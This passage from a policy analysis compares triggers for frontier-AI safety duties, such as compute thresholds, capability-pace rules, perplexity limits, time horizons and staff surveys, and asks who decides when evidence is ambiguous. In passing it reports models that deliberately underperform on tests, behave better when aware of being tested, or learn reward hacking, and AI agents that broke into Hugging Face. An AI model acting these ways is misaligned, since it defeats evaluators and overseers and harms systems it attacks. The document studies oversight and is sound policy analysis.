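The same model would be well under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In California, a developer that releases a model above this threshold must publish a report about it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's duties are similar, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Crossing the compute threshold brings more scrutiny under all three laws, but none of them forbids a company to train or release a model because of its compute.

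SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Companies now get much of a model's ability from this stage, so a law that counted only the original run would miss much of what makes a model capable. A recital to the AI Act also counts all compute used before release to make a model more capable, including compute used to generate training text with another model. SB 53 doesn't mention generating training text, so in California a small model might learn a good deal from a large one without the large model's compute being counted.

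### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) attributes the statement to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic seems to have counted roughly what SB 53 counts.

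A threshold meant to cover frontier models therefore missed more than half of a leading company's models in one year. It may still have covered the strongest. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above 10²⁶ operations, and that several earlier Opus models were below it. Anthropic has not said which models exceeded the threshold. But it may soon miss the strongest models too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his argument.

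The reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. An illustration in Anthropic's own policy supposes that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need a ninth as many in 2026:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 3) = 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

A compute threshold would then have to fall about tenfold in two years to keep covering equally capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a cut of this size, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most competitors, because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

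Catastrophe bonds deal with this kind of drift through scheduled resets, but the AI laws have no formula for resetting their thresholds. The AI Act tells the Commission to amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and SB 53 has a state agency recommend updates to its definitions every year. Officials must decide how far to move the number in both cases, and companies can lobby them. A formula would need an agreed measure of efficiency, and if that measure were wrong, every reset would repeat the error, as in Malawi.

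Lawmakers would also have to decide which models the threshold should cover. If they are worried about a particular level of ability, such as that of the best models in 2024, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, and it will apply to more developers over time. If they are worried about the few most capable models at any time, a falling threshold will cover many models that are well behind the frontier. The phrase "frontier model" suggests the second aim, but most of the dangers in the safety frameworks depend on what a model can do, whether or not a rival has a better one.

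### Compute as a first filter

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" but still recommend using it because a company can measure it easily and forecast it early. They would use compute to pick out models for closer examination, and capability tests to determine whether a model needs stricter safeguards.

This is a good argument, and Anthropic's disclosure doesn't refute it. A law can attach duties to compute before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. If the main duties are testing and reporting, a false trigger costs a large company little. Misses are more serious, because nobody takes a second look at the models a filter leaves out, and a threshold of 10²⁶ does produce misses. According to McCandlish, relying on that figure alone left a notable incident outside regulation, in which AI agents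 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

A lower threshold is therefore better for this purpose, since it leads to fewer misses, though also more false triggers. The EU's power to designate other models is also useful because it works like the second trigger in some insurance contracts.

Anthropic's figures are a bigger problem for stricter proposals, because several plans for international agreements assume, as backslashN points out, that governments can control dangerous AI by monitoring the largest clusters of chips. If a developer can train a frontier model on a modest cluster, an inspector who watches only the largest ones will miss it. Compute still matters a great deal to a company as a whole, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. An inspector might therefore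 learn more from a company's total compute than from its largest training run, but the three laws set their thresholds per model.

### A rule for the pace of progress

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold based on how fast AI is improving. Anterola and colleagues propose a single trigger for all three, which would be met when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. The factor of five comes from OpenAI's threshold, which Anterola and colleagues consider the hardest to meet. They argue that every company should be able to accept this trigger because each has already promised to act at that point or earlier.

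The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining scores on many tests into a single number. New, harder tests can be added as models master the old ones, so scores don't have to level off. The pace of progress is the gain in the index divided by the time between two models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier. In the baseline period, the same 16-point gain took 357 days, from Claude 3 Opus at 122 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 138.

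- Mythos Preview: 16 points ÷ 134 days × 365 = 43.6 points a year
- Baseline: 16 points ÷ 357 days × 365 = 16.4 points a year
- Ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.66

Because both gains are 16 points, the ratio is 357 ÷ 134. To meet the fivefold threshold, Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points instead of 16. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, so each could be slightly wrong, but an error of a point or two would not change the result. They also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only 61 days earlier. That gives a ratio of 3.29, which is still too low, and the period is too short to count.

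Newer figures allow a rough update. According to 机器之心, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index rose from 130 to 140.5 between June 2024 and February 2025, or about 16 points a year. The scores of its unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, or about 42 points a year. The second rate is about 2.7 times the first, almost the same ratio as for Mythos Preview. But outsiders could not have calculated this ratio until Anthropic published the scores in December. A rule that uses only released models will lag behind the models a company has in its laboratory, where automated research would happen.

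#### Five times for three months, or twice for a year

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, which Anterola and colleagues take to mean a doubling that lasts a year. They show that this implies the same extra progress as five times the trend for three months. With a baseline of 16 points a year:

| Threshold | Normal gain in the period | Gain at the threshold | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
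| Five times trend for three months | 4 points | 20 points | 16 points |
| Twice trend for one year | 16 points | 32 points | 16 points |

Either way, the company gains one extra year of ordinary progress. The general formula is:

extra years of progress = (multiple of trend − 1) × length of the period in years

This gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 extra year of progress for OpenAI's threshold and 1 × 1 = 1 for Anthropic's. The two match only if OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two extra years.

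Even with the assumption, a company can meet one threshold without meeting the other. If Anthropic kept up the pace of Mythos Preview, 2.66 times the trend, it would more than double its pace and gain an extra year of progress in about seven months, but it would never meet the fivefold threshold. The common rule therefore can't replace Anthropic's threshold, because any company that meets the common rule should have met Anthropic's threshold much earlier.

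Anthropic's measured pace may already be close to a doubling. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which runs from far below a doubling to well past it. METR could not show readers how to narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

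#### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Suppose a company's pace rises by half every year, from 16 points in the first year to 24, 36, 54 and 81 in the next four. A rule that requires more than a 1.5-fold increase over the previous year would never be met, even though progress is about five times as fast by the fifth year as in the first. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the baseline to a past period. A catastrophe bond's reset does the opposite and adjusts for change, but here the change is the danger, and adjusting for it would hide it.

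Choosing the baseline period is harder. OpenAI's threshold compares progress with 2024, and Anthropic's used to compare it with 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies started to rely on reinforcement learning. A baseline from before that date would therefore be much slower. If the baseline for Mythos Preview had been slower by the same factor of 1.9, its ratio would have been 2.66 × 1.9 = 5.05, just enough to meet the fivefold threshold. Because the choice of period can determine whether the trigger is met, the parties have to make it before they know the scores.

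Calculating the index also requires assuming that a gain of one point means as much at 150 as at 125, and nobody can check this with an instrument, as they could a pressure reading. The choice of tests matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, so an index with fewer tests of those subjects would show less of it. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the index's slope doesn't depend much on which tests it includes, but they accept that each new test will need checking.

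#### Why the rule is late, and what it can't explain

The rule can only register progress that has already happened. Mythos Preview's gain came from research done before it existed, which its predecessors may have helped with. If AI is speeding up research, the next period will probably be faster still. By the time the fivefold threshold is met, a company will have made 15 months of ordinary progress in three. This delay is a weakness in a trigger that has to take effect before the harm, although Anterola and colleagues regard it as an advantage because it makes the rule cautious enough for every company to accept. Anthropic's own wording partly avoids the problem by letting the company act on progress it expects, but an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check than a score.

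The rule also doesn't identify the cause of a speedup. A company might speed up because AI does its research, because it bought more chips, or because it adopted a method its rivals already had. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, argues for the last explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If the first acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning, the second could have come from Anthropic adopting it later.

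METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone. The difference between 1.7 and 2 could matter to Anthropic, whose threshold compares the actual pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI. Under that comparison, METR's central estimates put the company slightly below the threshold.

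Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for a sudden rise in a company's compute, which would point to a cause of faster progress other than automation. They also argue that the cause may not matter much, because faster progress of any kind gives society less time to prepare for new weapons or cyberattacks. This argument is persuasive if the trigger leads to more testing or better security, but less so if it leads to measures meant to stop runaway self-improvement, since a company that has merely caught up with its rivals may slow down again by itself.

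### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by another measure, perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its perplexity is lower when it gives more probability to the tokens that do come next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is 0.69 in this example.

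Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and before reinforcement learning. Perplexity has some of the advantages of air pressure. It is one number that reflects general ability, it is available early, and unlike most tests it is far from saturated. Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

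He expects "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. That could happen soon. OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. 机器之心 puts an unreleased OpenAI model at 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, the next models would reach 0.70 in two to three months:

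(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 = 0.21 years

This acceleration also bears on nostalgebraist's argument. Reinforcement learning can't explain a faster fall in perplexity, because developers measure perplexity before that stage. Anthropic's figures show a similar break. Three of its models between June 2024 and February 2025 had the same loss, 0.279, but its best unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November 2026. So something besides reinforcement learning has sped up too, though it could as easily be larger training runs or better data as AI researchers. The measurements may also be misleading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

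#### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own figures and argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as a limit. The most damaging is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's models show. The table uses figures from 机器之心, and the scores are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

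| Model | Logarithm of perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, a false trigger, and allowed the much more capable o3, a missed one. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit set in 2023 could have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

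The second drawback is that developers could make perplexity look worse at little cost, because customers don't pay for it.

The third concerns how companies might comply with the limit. They could take a smaller pretrained model and apply far more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by illegitimate means. He supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. The misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the audit covered only four models, and Kaplan concedes that the largest may have behaved well because it was the most aware of being tested. On the other hand, OpenAI has found that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor.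 Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve as well. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

#### Whether the problems are fixable

Companies split text into tokens differently, so their average losses per token are not directly comparable. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead is a simple way to remove the difference. The companies would also have to use the same text, since OpenAI's figures come from its own computer code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build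 a shared set of texts.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried that, while a limit is in force, developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them at full scale. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, models could then improve very quickly, and anyone who stole the methods could use them at any time. They still think perplexity limits would do more good than harm, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare. But they suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on perplexity alone would not prevent the development it was meant to delay.

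Kaplan would instead keep perplexity as an early warning and combine it with the capabilities index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's share of the work on new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. These combinations would leave less out, but neither proposal yet specifies a number at which a company would have to act, or what happens when the measures conflict.

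### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR popularized the measure, which is appealing as a trigger because people outside AI can understand it. A threshold of 40 hours, for example, would be "a week's work". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks, and finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

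That speed is also what makes it hard to measure. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once models can do nearly all of them, the test is saturated. METR then has to write longer tasks and pay people to complete them, since it can't otherwise know how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task:

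50 × 2 × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

At specialists' rates, this could easily cost more than $1 million. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year and so will the cost, whereas a barometer doesn't become more expensive as storms get stronger. By then, each person would need eight working weeks to finish one task, and the horizon would grow by about 40 percent in that time.

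Using longer tasks doesn't solve the problem of which tasks to include. METR's measurements work best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning is also most effective on those tasks. METR also tried tasks that need judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is probably closer to these tasks than to fixing software, so a trigger based on the 27-hour figure could go off well before AI can replace researchers.

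### Clean measurements and close links to danger

The most objective measurements are the ones a developer can take earliest, before the model has acquired most of the abilities that might make it dangerous. A developer can know the compute before training, the perplexity after pretraining, and an index score only when the rest of training is finished. Each later measurement is more closely linked to danger but depends on more choices that people can dispute, such as which tests to include and which years to use as a baseline.

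The trade is worse for some dangers than for others. In automated AI research, much of the danger is the speed of progress, so a rule based on pace has less basis risk than it would for weapons. Pace is a better trigger than compute for this danger, even if the index measuring it is imperfect. For weapons and cyberattacks, neither compute nor pace shows whether a model can help someone through the steps of an attack, so a company still needs capability tests.

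Training compute is the better trigger for light duties that have to start early, such as notifying a regulator or scheduling tests. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations, with a power to add efficient models that fall below it, would work fairly well for this. The threshold would be a poor trigger for stopping a release, because it would stop many harmless models and give companies even more reason to train dangerous ones with less compute.

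## Who decides whether the line has been crossed when the evidence is unclear?

A catastrophe bond that Mexico bought in 2012 came close to its thresholds twice during its three-year term, and the evidence was poor both times. The bond protected FONDEN, the federal disaster fund. The payout from one $100 million part depended on the central pressure of any hurricane that entered a box more than a thousand miles long along the Pacific coast. According to Moody's RMS, FONDEN would get the full $100 million if the pressure was 920 millibars or lower, and $50 million if it was between 920 and 932.

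Hurricane Odile, which cost insurers more than $1.2 billion, hit the resort city of Cabo San Lucas in September 2014. Research planes measure a hurricane's pressure at sea but rarely over land, and the instruments at the local airport had failed hours earlier. The only reading at landfall came from Josh Morgerman, an amateur storm chaser, who recorded 943.1 millibars in a badly damaged hotel. The US National Hurricane Center relied on his reading and estimated the pressure at 941 millibars, which was too high for the bond to pay anything. Without his reading, the Center would have had to work from one of 923 at sea and one of about 973 taken much further north, 12 hours after the storm came ashore. Moody's RMS thinks this could have put the pressure at the edge of the bond's geographic box at 932 or lower, which was low enough for the bond to pay $50 million.

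Hurricane Patricia followed in October 2015. It was the strongest hurricane on record in the region, but it weakened very quickly before reaching a thinly populated stretch of coast. The Hurricane Center first estimated a pressure of 920 millibars at landfall, which pointed to a full payout. The following February, the Center's final report, *Hurricane Patricia* (Kimberlain, Blake and Cangialosi, 2016), raised the estimate to 932, with an uncertainty of 2 to 3 millibars. The new figure was inferred from readings of 934.2 and 941.0 at two weather stations and 937.8 from Morgerman, who was again close to the storm's center.

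The bond depended on the pressure where the storm entered the box, which was offshore. AIR Worldwide, the calculation agent, had to draw a straight line between the last two points on the official track, 878 millibars at sea and 932 at landfall. Artemis' *MultiCat Mexico 2012 Class C cat bond notes officially a 50% loss* cites a source who did the same sum and got about 923. That puts the edge of the box roughly five-sixths of the way along the line:

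878 + 5/6 × (932 − 878) = 923

If the landfall pressure had been 3 millibars lower, which the Center's margin of error allowed, the result would have been half a millibar from a full payout:

878 + 5/6 × (929 − 878) = 920.5

Nobody knows the true pressure at the edge of the box, but the payout depended on the Center's final track data, which the bond's documents named as the source. Artemis' *NHC's Patricia pressure uncertainty could be unhelpful for MultiCat* pointed out that the 932 millibars in that data would count whatever error the Center attached to it. AIR could not average the readings or choose the one it found most convincing. It put the official figures through the agreed formula and reported that Mexico was due $50 million.

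This arrangement still relied on human judgment, since three meteorologists had to decide how much weight to give a barometer in a hotel. But they worked for neither side, and their job was to describe the storm rather than decide whether the bond paid out.

The procedure was slow, though. Investors waited about three and a half months, and the contract had a time limit, after which AIR would have used the Center's original data instead. Artemis reports that the limit was close when the final report appeared, and that the original data made a full payout look much more likely. A longer delay at the Hurricane Center could therefore have been worth another $50 million to Mexico. Artemis also expected investors to sue if the calculation had come out at exactly 920. And the bond paid for the wrong storm, because Patricia did FONDEN little harm. (Whether an investor could tamper with a reading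 is a separate problem.)

### What ten attempts can show

The error in a capability test is often much larger. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack. Its measured success rate is zero, but its real rate could be well above that. The usual 95 percent interval extends up to the rate at which ten straight failures would have only a 2.5 percent chance of happening, which is about 31 percent:

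(1 − 0.31)¹⁰ ≈ 0.025

Ten failures in ten attempts can't rule out that a model succeeds almost one time in three. GPT-5.5's first result on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network was 2 successes in 10 attempts, which gives a confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent for its success rate.

The rule that Anterola and colleagues propose for this test fires on any success at all, because one in ten already puts the lower end of the interval at 0.25 percent. This is reasonable, since a model with no chance of completing the attack would never complete it. But whether the rule catches a given model depends on how often the testers try. If a model really succeeds 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

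1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40 percent

With 50 attempts, it is 92 percent.

Testers should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. Otherwise a company could run three batches of ten and report only a batch with no successes. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 60 percent chance of no successes in a single batch, but a 94 percent chance of no successes in at least one of three. Fixing the number also prevents a critic from repeating the test until the model succeeds once.

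However, it doesn't make ten attempts more informative. The number of attempts is in effect part of the threshold, so whoever chooses that number also chooses how capable a model must be before the trigger is likely to fire. It also doesn't help with errors that affect every attempt. If the token limit is too low, or the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, more attempts will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

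### Who has to prove what?

Suppose a commitment covers any model that completes the attack more than 5 percent of the time. One company adds safeguards only if its tests show that the rate is above 5 percent. Another adds them unless its tests show that the rate is below 5 percent.

| Test result | 95 percent interval | Safeguards only if tests show danger | Safeguards unless tests show safety |
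|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | No | Yes |
| 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% | No | Yes |
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% | Yes | Yes |
| 0 of 72 | 0 to 5% | No | No |

The first company could release a model without adding safeguards even if the model had completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. It also has a reason to test as little as possible, because a few attempts rarely prove anything. The second company has to keep testing if it wants to avoid the safeguards.

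This burden is light for cyberattacks. A typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra on the institute's harder network cost $168, so 72 attempts would cost about $12,000. In biology, each attempt requires a person to work in a laboratory for weeks, and even the trial with 153 participants did not settle whether AI had doubled their chance of success. A company that had to prove safety in biology might need to keep its safeguards for years.

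Anthropic took on this second kind of burden in October 2024, when it began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. But its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough, so those two people determine how much the company has to prove.

The decision also needs a deadline, or a company can leave the question open while it goes on using the model. Mexico's bond would have fallen back on the first estimate if time had run out. This was tolerable because neither Mexico nor the investors could slow down the Hurricane Center. An AI company controls its own testing and would otherwise gain by delaying, so the stricter safeguards should apply if it misses the deadline.

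Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. Until Anthropic makes that determination, the 30 days don't start, and outsiders have to wait for its regular Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and discuss whether its models have crossed any thresholds.

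### Precautionary activation

When companies have been unsure whether a model has crossed a biological weapons threshold, they have mostly used precautionary activation, which means applying the stricter safeguards because they can't rule out that it has. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, as High capability in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

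This approach can protect the public before the science is settled. Laboratory trials have not established how much models help novices, so if Anthropic had waited for proof before adding its filters, they might still not be in place.

One drawback of this approach is that the company never makes a finding that anyone else has to respond to. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it admitted that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic could act on this uncertainty itself, but the uncertainty was "a weak external case" for asking others to do the same.

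A second drawback is that the trigger stops distinguishing between models. If no available test can rule out the danger, every new model gets the safeguards, and the commitment is no longer conditional. That is acceptable when the safeguard is a filter on biology questions, although the filter inconveniences some legitimate researchers. It would be much harder to accept if the safeguard were a pause in development.

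A simple calculation shows why. A precaution is worth taking when the chance that the model is dangerous is higher than:

cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent if the model is dangerous

People who agree about a test result can still disagree about what to do, because they expect different amounts of harm. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $5 billion of harm, and either filters or a delay would prevent it. Filters that cost $50 million are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 percent. A delay that costs $2.5 billion is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50 percent. But if the possible harm is $500 billion, the same delay is worthwhile at any chance above 0.5 percent.

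The cost of safeguards also affects whether a company is willing to find that a model has crossed the line. Anthropic says it could afford the ASL-3 protections, but that the measures it had sketched for more capable models might be impossible for one company to carry out alone. GovAI reports that another reason Anthropic rewrote its policy was that the expensive consequences of declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold gave it an incentive not to do so. A default to safeguards works best when they are cheap, because a company is most tempted to interpret the evidence in its own favor when safeguards are expensive.

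### Asking the staff

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the threshold for automated AI research was whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model scored too close to the maximum on most tests of autonomous work for them to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, their answers would not have shown whether they thought the chance was 1 percent or 49 percent.

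Five participants first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it received only summaries of those conversations. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any errors it corrected would tend to be overestimates of risk. Staff could also see from the survey's title that it concerned a safety threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

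METR raised another objection that would apply even to a perfect survey. AI might carry out all the experiments and engineering while people still choose the direction of the research. Progress could then speed up dramatically without the model replacing a researcher.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by this model was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field (METR, 2026). The absence of such reports is reassuring, but it came from months of public use. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model, so a trigger that has to work before release can't depend on it.

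METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1 percent. These changes would make a survey more informative, but respondents would still be judging their employer's product. METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because developers in one of its earlier experiments judged this poorly. Surveys have remained part of the evidence, and Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section of internal survey results.

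Anthropic took one precaution that didn't depend on the survey. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risk of sabotage once a model crossed the research threshold. Anthropic decided to write such reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold. Applying the requirement early required little work and avoided an argument over a threshold that nobody could measure well.

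### Harder cases in the second half of 2026

By August 2026, the evidence on automated research was even less clear. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had saturated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeing signs that its models were speeding up research, and that it did not plan to release a more powerful model, known only as Model 2.

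The other measurements of Model 2 gave conflicting results. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) compares two of them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the model, because Anthropic may have trained it for internal research rather than general use. The bond's documents would have specified in advance which figure counted. Both figures matter under Anthropic's policy, because the company counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research staff or if AI progress doubles its pace. But the policy doesn't specify which test determines whether either condition has been met.

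Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after several incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Senior people had argued on both sides. This is a good example of a company choosing caution when it was unsure, but the decision was easy because no particular safeguard in the policy depends on which of the two ratings applies.

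Anthropic's decision about new kinds of weapon was less cautious. It said its models might give significant uplift to the relevant groups but did not meet its threshold. The wording it had replaced in May covered any model that could "significantly help" such groups, and the same evidence might well have led to the opposite decision under that wording.

Mowshowitz thinks companies should honor a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing "should not count", because people rushing to release a product will find reasons to excuse it. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changes that affect a pending decision. His argument is the stronger one here. The new wording may describe the danger more accurately, but honoring the old wording would have been a fairly small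 burden. The company would have had to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and send policymakers recommendations about the most worrying threats.

### What outside reviewers can do

Anthropic's policy now provides for external review of its Risk Reports. A review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers need relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. They also can't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation.

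The reviewers see the whole report except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold. They assess its evidence and reasoning, state any disagreements, and comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. The table compares their role with AIR's in the Mexican bond.

| | Calculation agent for Mexico's bond | External reviewer of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What was the pressure where the storm entered the box? | Do the evidence and reasoning support the company's conclusions? |
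| Evidence | The Hurricane Center's final track data | The company's own report and its answers to questions |
| If time runs out | The agent uses the Center's original data | Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, with no stated fallback |
| Effect of the finding | Determines the payout | Public criticism; two company officials still decide |

METR has published several reviews that the policy did not require. The first accompanied a practice report on misalignment by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it published its criticism of the staff survey. The Trust had not requested a review when the August Risk Report appeared, but METR's *Updates* lists reviews of the report's sections on misalignment (October 20) and automated research (November 5).

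In the May review, METR got access to unpublished material and found a miscounted answer that no one without that access could have noticed. It expected Anthropic to correct the error, and it told the public that the evidence was inadequate. But the review didn't oblige Anthropic to gather better evidence or add safeguards. Anthropic could also veto publication during this trial period, though it didn't do so or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact sensitive details but not block a review.

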